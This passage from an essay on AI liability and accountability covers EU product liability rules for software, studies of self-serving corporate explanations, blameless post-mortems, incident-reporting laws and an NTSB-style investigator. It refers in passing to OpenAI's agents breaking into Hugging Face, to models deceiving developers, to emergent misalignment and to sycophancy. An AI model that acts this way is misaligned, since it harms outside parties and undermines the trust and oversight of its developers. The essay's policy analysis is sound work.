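Burton had a practical reason for ignoring it. An inquiry into precautions also has to cover which tests existed, what they cost and whether earlier research would have made them cheaper. In case he was wrong to ignore it, he carried out that inquiry anyway, and found that the authorities could have taken precautions from March 1988 and detected the infection from March 1990. Routine screening began only in September 1991. The authorities would therefore have lost on a standard close to the second of the five questions, whether anyone could have found the problem at a reasonable cost. But answering that question took up much of a months-long trial, which few injured people can afford.

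If we apply the five questions strictly here, the whole infection counts as at least partly a planning error, because doctors already knew of the risk. That seems unfair to the people who ran the service before there was any way of screening blood. They could have warned patients and arranged compensation, but they could not have removed the virus. Burton made the authorities pay without finding that they had been careless. Public arguments about AI failures tend to confuse whether someone should pay with whether they were careless.

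### The new European rules on software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. A developer can still use the development risks defence by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the introductory notes in a text published by the Council of the European Union, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew.

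Under one of those notes, which applies almost directly to AI developers, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. On this view, the manufacturer chose to sell an unpredictable product.

If courts follow Burton, the defence will rarely protect developers against claims over known faults. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million medical questions a month and one answer in a million is dangerous. The developer can expect about 100 dangerous answers a month but cannot predict which ones, just as the blood authorities knew of the risk but could not identify the bad units. Sycophancy would probably count as a known fault too, because Sharma and colleagues published their tests in 2023.

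Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could not have read about emergent misalignment, which researchers first reported in 2025. The defence might therefore succeed if the defect is "training on bad code makes the model malicious elsewhere", but it was already common knowledge that "trained models sometimes give harmful answers". Burton said only that the defect is "generic", without specifying how broadly to describe it.

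Developers may do better by arguing that there was no defect, since the public knows that chatbots make mistakes. Burton allowed that a risk might not count as a defect if people fully understood and accepted it. But under the new directive's notes, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A short disclaimer under every answer that the model may be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough.

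Several other rules take account of how developers supply software:

- Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the sale. They cannot do so if it came from software or an update under their control, which would cover most changes to a hosted model.
- The relevant state of knowledge includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that can still update its model therefore has to keep up with new research. It is less clear what happens if someone is hurt in May by a fault that researchers first make discoverable in June.
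- A claimant who can make a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI system to win.

Under the last rule, a system's complexity is a reason to shift the burden of proof, so a company that says its system is too complicated for anyone to have foreseen a fault may help the claimant.

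The directive would still have covered few of the failures described earlier, even if they had happened in Europe under the new rules. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data. Hugging Face could not use it, nor could a programmer who wasted a week on Claude's degraded answers. Someone could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness caused by a flattering chatbot.

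Its effect will also vary by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed the necessary national laws. Finland planned to keep its long-standing exclusion of the development risks defence, so a developer there would be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Germany planned to keep the defence, except for genetically engineered products, and its parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) pointed out that Austria had no government bill five days before the deadline.

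Members of the European Parliament are still arguing about whether AI needs separate liability rules, after the Commission dropped an earlier proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member on the use of novelty as an excuse: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison makes the case for strict liability well, because the owner of a burnt house loses just as much whether or not the charger was new. It is unfair to developers in one respect, since engineers understand chargers far better than language models.

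### How companies explain bad results

No court appears to have ruled yet on what the developers in the five AI cases should have foreseen, so most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies. For decades, management researchers have studied how far companies can be trusted to explain their own failures.

James Bettman and Barton Weitz published one of the first such studies in 1983. They examined 181 letters to shareholders from American annual reports for 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. They classified each explanation by whether the cause lay inside or outside the company, whether it was lasting, and whether managers could control it. Companies cited outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often for bad results than for good ones. The study could not establish that executives were protecting themselves, although the pattern looks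 self-serving. Managers who expect their plans to work may sincerely look outside the company for the cause when those plans fail.

In the same year, Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer compared the letters of 81 companies whose share prices had risen or fallen sharply. They also found that executives claimed credit for good results and blamed circumstances for bad ones. Self-flattering letters tended to precede a rise in the share price, so investors may have believed them. But many things affect share prices, and managers may have written more cheerfully because they had good reason to expect a recovery.

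Blaming circumstances suggests that managers are not in control. In a 1984 study of 18 companies over 18 years, Gerald Salancik and James Meindl reported that managers of firms with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable firms did. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens studied the reports of 14 companies over 21 years and found in 2004 that companies that attributed bad results to causes they could control had higher share prices a year later. An admission of fault can therefore also be good public relations, and a frank post-mortem does not prove that a company has told everything.

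In a 2014 study of earnings announcements, Michael Kimbrough and Isabella Wang found that when a company blamed bad results on outside causes, investors punished it less if its competitors also had bad news or if its earnings usually moved with its industry's. Readers of AI post-mortems can make the same comparison. But a failure that competitors share may only mean that the whole industry skipped the same check, as the tug owners without radios had done.

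These studies need some adjustment before they apply to AI. A developer that blames complexity or emergent behaviour is naming a cause inside its own product, so a researcher who sorted causes only into internal and external would count this as accepting responsibility. Bettman and Weitz also classified causes by whether managers could control them, which is more revealing here. Nobody seems to have classified a large set of AI post-mortems this way. OpenAI twice left earlier doubts or warnings out of its first account, but a few cases chosen for their prominence cannot show how common self-serving explanations are.

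### Blameless post-mortems

Software engineers have their own tradition of explaining failures while deliberately avoiding blame. John Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, described it in a widely read 2012 article. Engineers who have contributed to an outage give a detailed account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. According to Google's 2016 handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, the writer of a post-mortem should assume that everyone meant well and acted properly on the information they had.

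An engineer who expects to be dismissed for typing the wrong command will hide the mistake or describe it vaguely. The company will then not learn why the command looked right, and the next engineer can repeat the mistake. Blame also ends an investigation too early, before it can find a more useful explanation, such as two commands that look almost alike but have very different effects.

In 1996 Amy Edmondson reported a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She had expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they recorded more. She thought this was because nurses on those teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. The study was small and does not prove that openness prevents harm, but it suggests that a low number of reported errors may be a bad sign.

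Critics object that blameless reports leave nobody responsible. Such a report can describe decisions as if they were events, so that a check "was missed" and a warning "did not reach" anyone. This protects the engineer on call, who probably deserves it, but it equally protects the executive who set the release date or refused to pay for monitoring, who needs it much less. The Google handbook's assumption that people acted properly on what they knew resembles the Rendulic rule, but it leaves out the tribunal's insistence that people in charge must obtain the information they need.

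Defenders reply that a good post-mortem assigns responsibility by giving each repair to a named person with a deadline. This establishes who must make the repairs, but a company whose failure has hurt outsiders also owes them an account of how it happened.

Much of the conflict disappears if a post-mortem identifies decisions and the level at which people made them, but doesn't name junior staff. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack left out the employees' reasoning. The report assigned no blame, but it also lacked the most valuable part of a blameless post-mortem. Allspaw's method would have filled this gap because it centres on what people thought at the time.

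### What developers must report

Reporting laws could fill such gaps because companies must comply with them. The main laws differ in what they cover and how quickly they require a report.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable models | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
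| What | Incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | National market surveillance authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
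| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Article 73 is the most detailed of these, but it will apply to little until the postponed rules take effect. The provider will then have to investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 55 matters more today for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A voluntary code of practice supplements Article 55 with firmer deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

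California's threshold for reporting AI incidents under SB 53 has already proved too high. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, gives loss of control as an example of a reportable incident, but the statute counts it only if someone dies or is physically injured. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

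Even with a lower threshold, an official could read a complete and truthful report and be unable to answer most of the five questions. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not require the company to disclose whether anyone had raised a doubt beforehand, whether something similar had happened before, or what safeguards were in place.

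The deadline has a similar weakness. A 15-day limit counted from the day OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack would have expired a day before the company first disclosed the activity in May, and about three weeks before its full report. A fast first report is valuable because other developers may be running the same kind of test, but the law would also have to require a fuller report once the company knows more.

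The public may learn little from the reports, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may ask for trade secrets to be removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary by 1 January 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report. A company will write more freely if competitors and attackers cannot read its report, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from comparing the report with what the company says in public.

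New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A basic limitation of all these laws is that the company accused of the failure determines what happened and writes the report.

### Investigators with their own evidence

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its own investigators rather than leaving the investigation to the airline or the manufacturer. The board is an independent federal agency with five members, separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. It takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, interviews staff, and can compel companies to hand over documents. It then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes.

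The board cannot fine anyone or change a regulation, and by law its conclusions about the cause cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. As in a blameless post-mortem, witnesses have less reason to fear the report, but here the investigators do not work for the company.

Its investigation of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows why that matters. On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal. In March the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the people who worked on its doors. Boeing provided the names soon afterwards.

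When the board announced its findings in June 2025, it gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that its workers needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. Workers had made a mistake in leaving out the bolts, but Boeing was responsible for a system in which an unrecorded removal could go unnoticed. The board could reach this conclusion because it had examined Boeing's records and earlier problems with the same procedure, instead of relying on the company's summary.

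AI has no comparable body with the power to demand evidence. Wijk and colleagues could study OpenAI's agents only within limits the company had agreed to, and METR's wider access to Anthropic also depends on an agreement. A board like the NTSB could have demanded OpenAI's record of the 27 June alert and interviewed the people who handled it. It could also have questioned Irregular as well as Anthropic about who was supposed to seal the exercises. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation, so an evaluator that upsets a developer may lose access.

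The NTSB's methods would not transfer perfectly to AI. The NTSB depends on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to help it understand the aircraft, which gives them some influence over the inquiry, and an AI board would depend on developers even more. AI models also misbehave more often than planes crash, and unlike a crash, the misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. A board would therefore have to choose a few incidents to investigate, and would need developers to keep their logs long enough for it to do so.

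Delay is another difficulty. A full NTSB investigation commonly takes one to two years, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. But the board usually publishes a preliminary report of the basic facts within about a month, before it decides on a cause. Anthropic's hasty verdict on its models in July 2026 is a good reason for developers to report the facts first and decide on a cause later.
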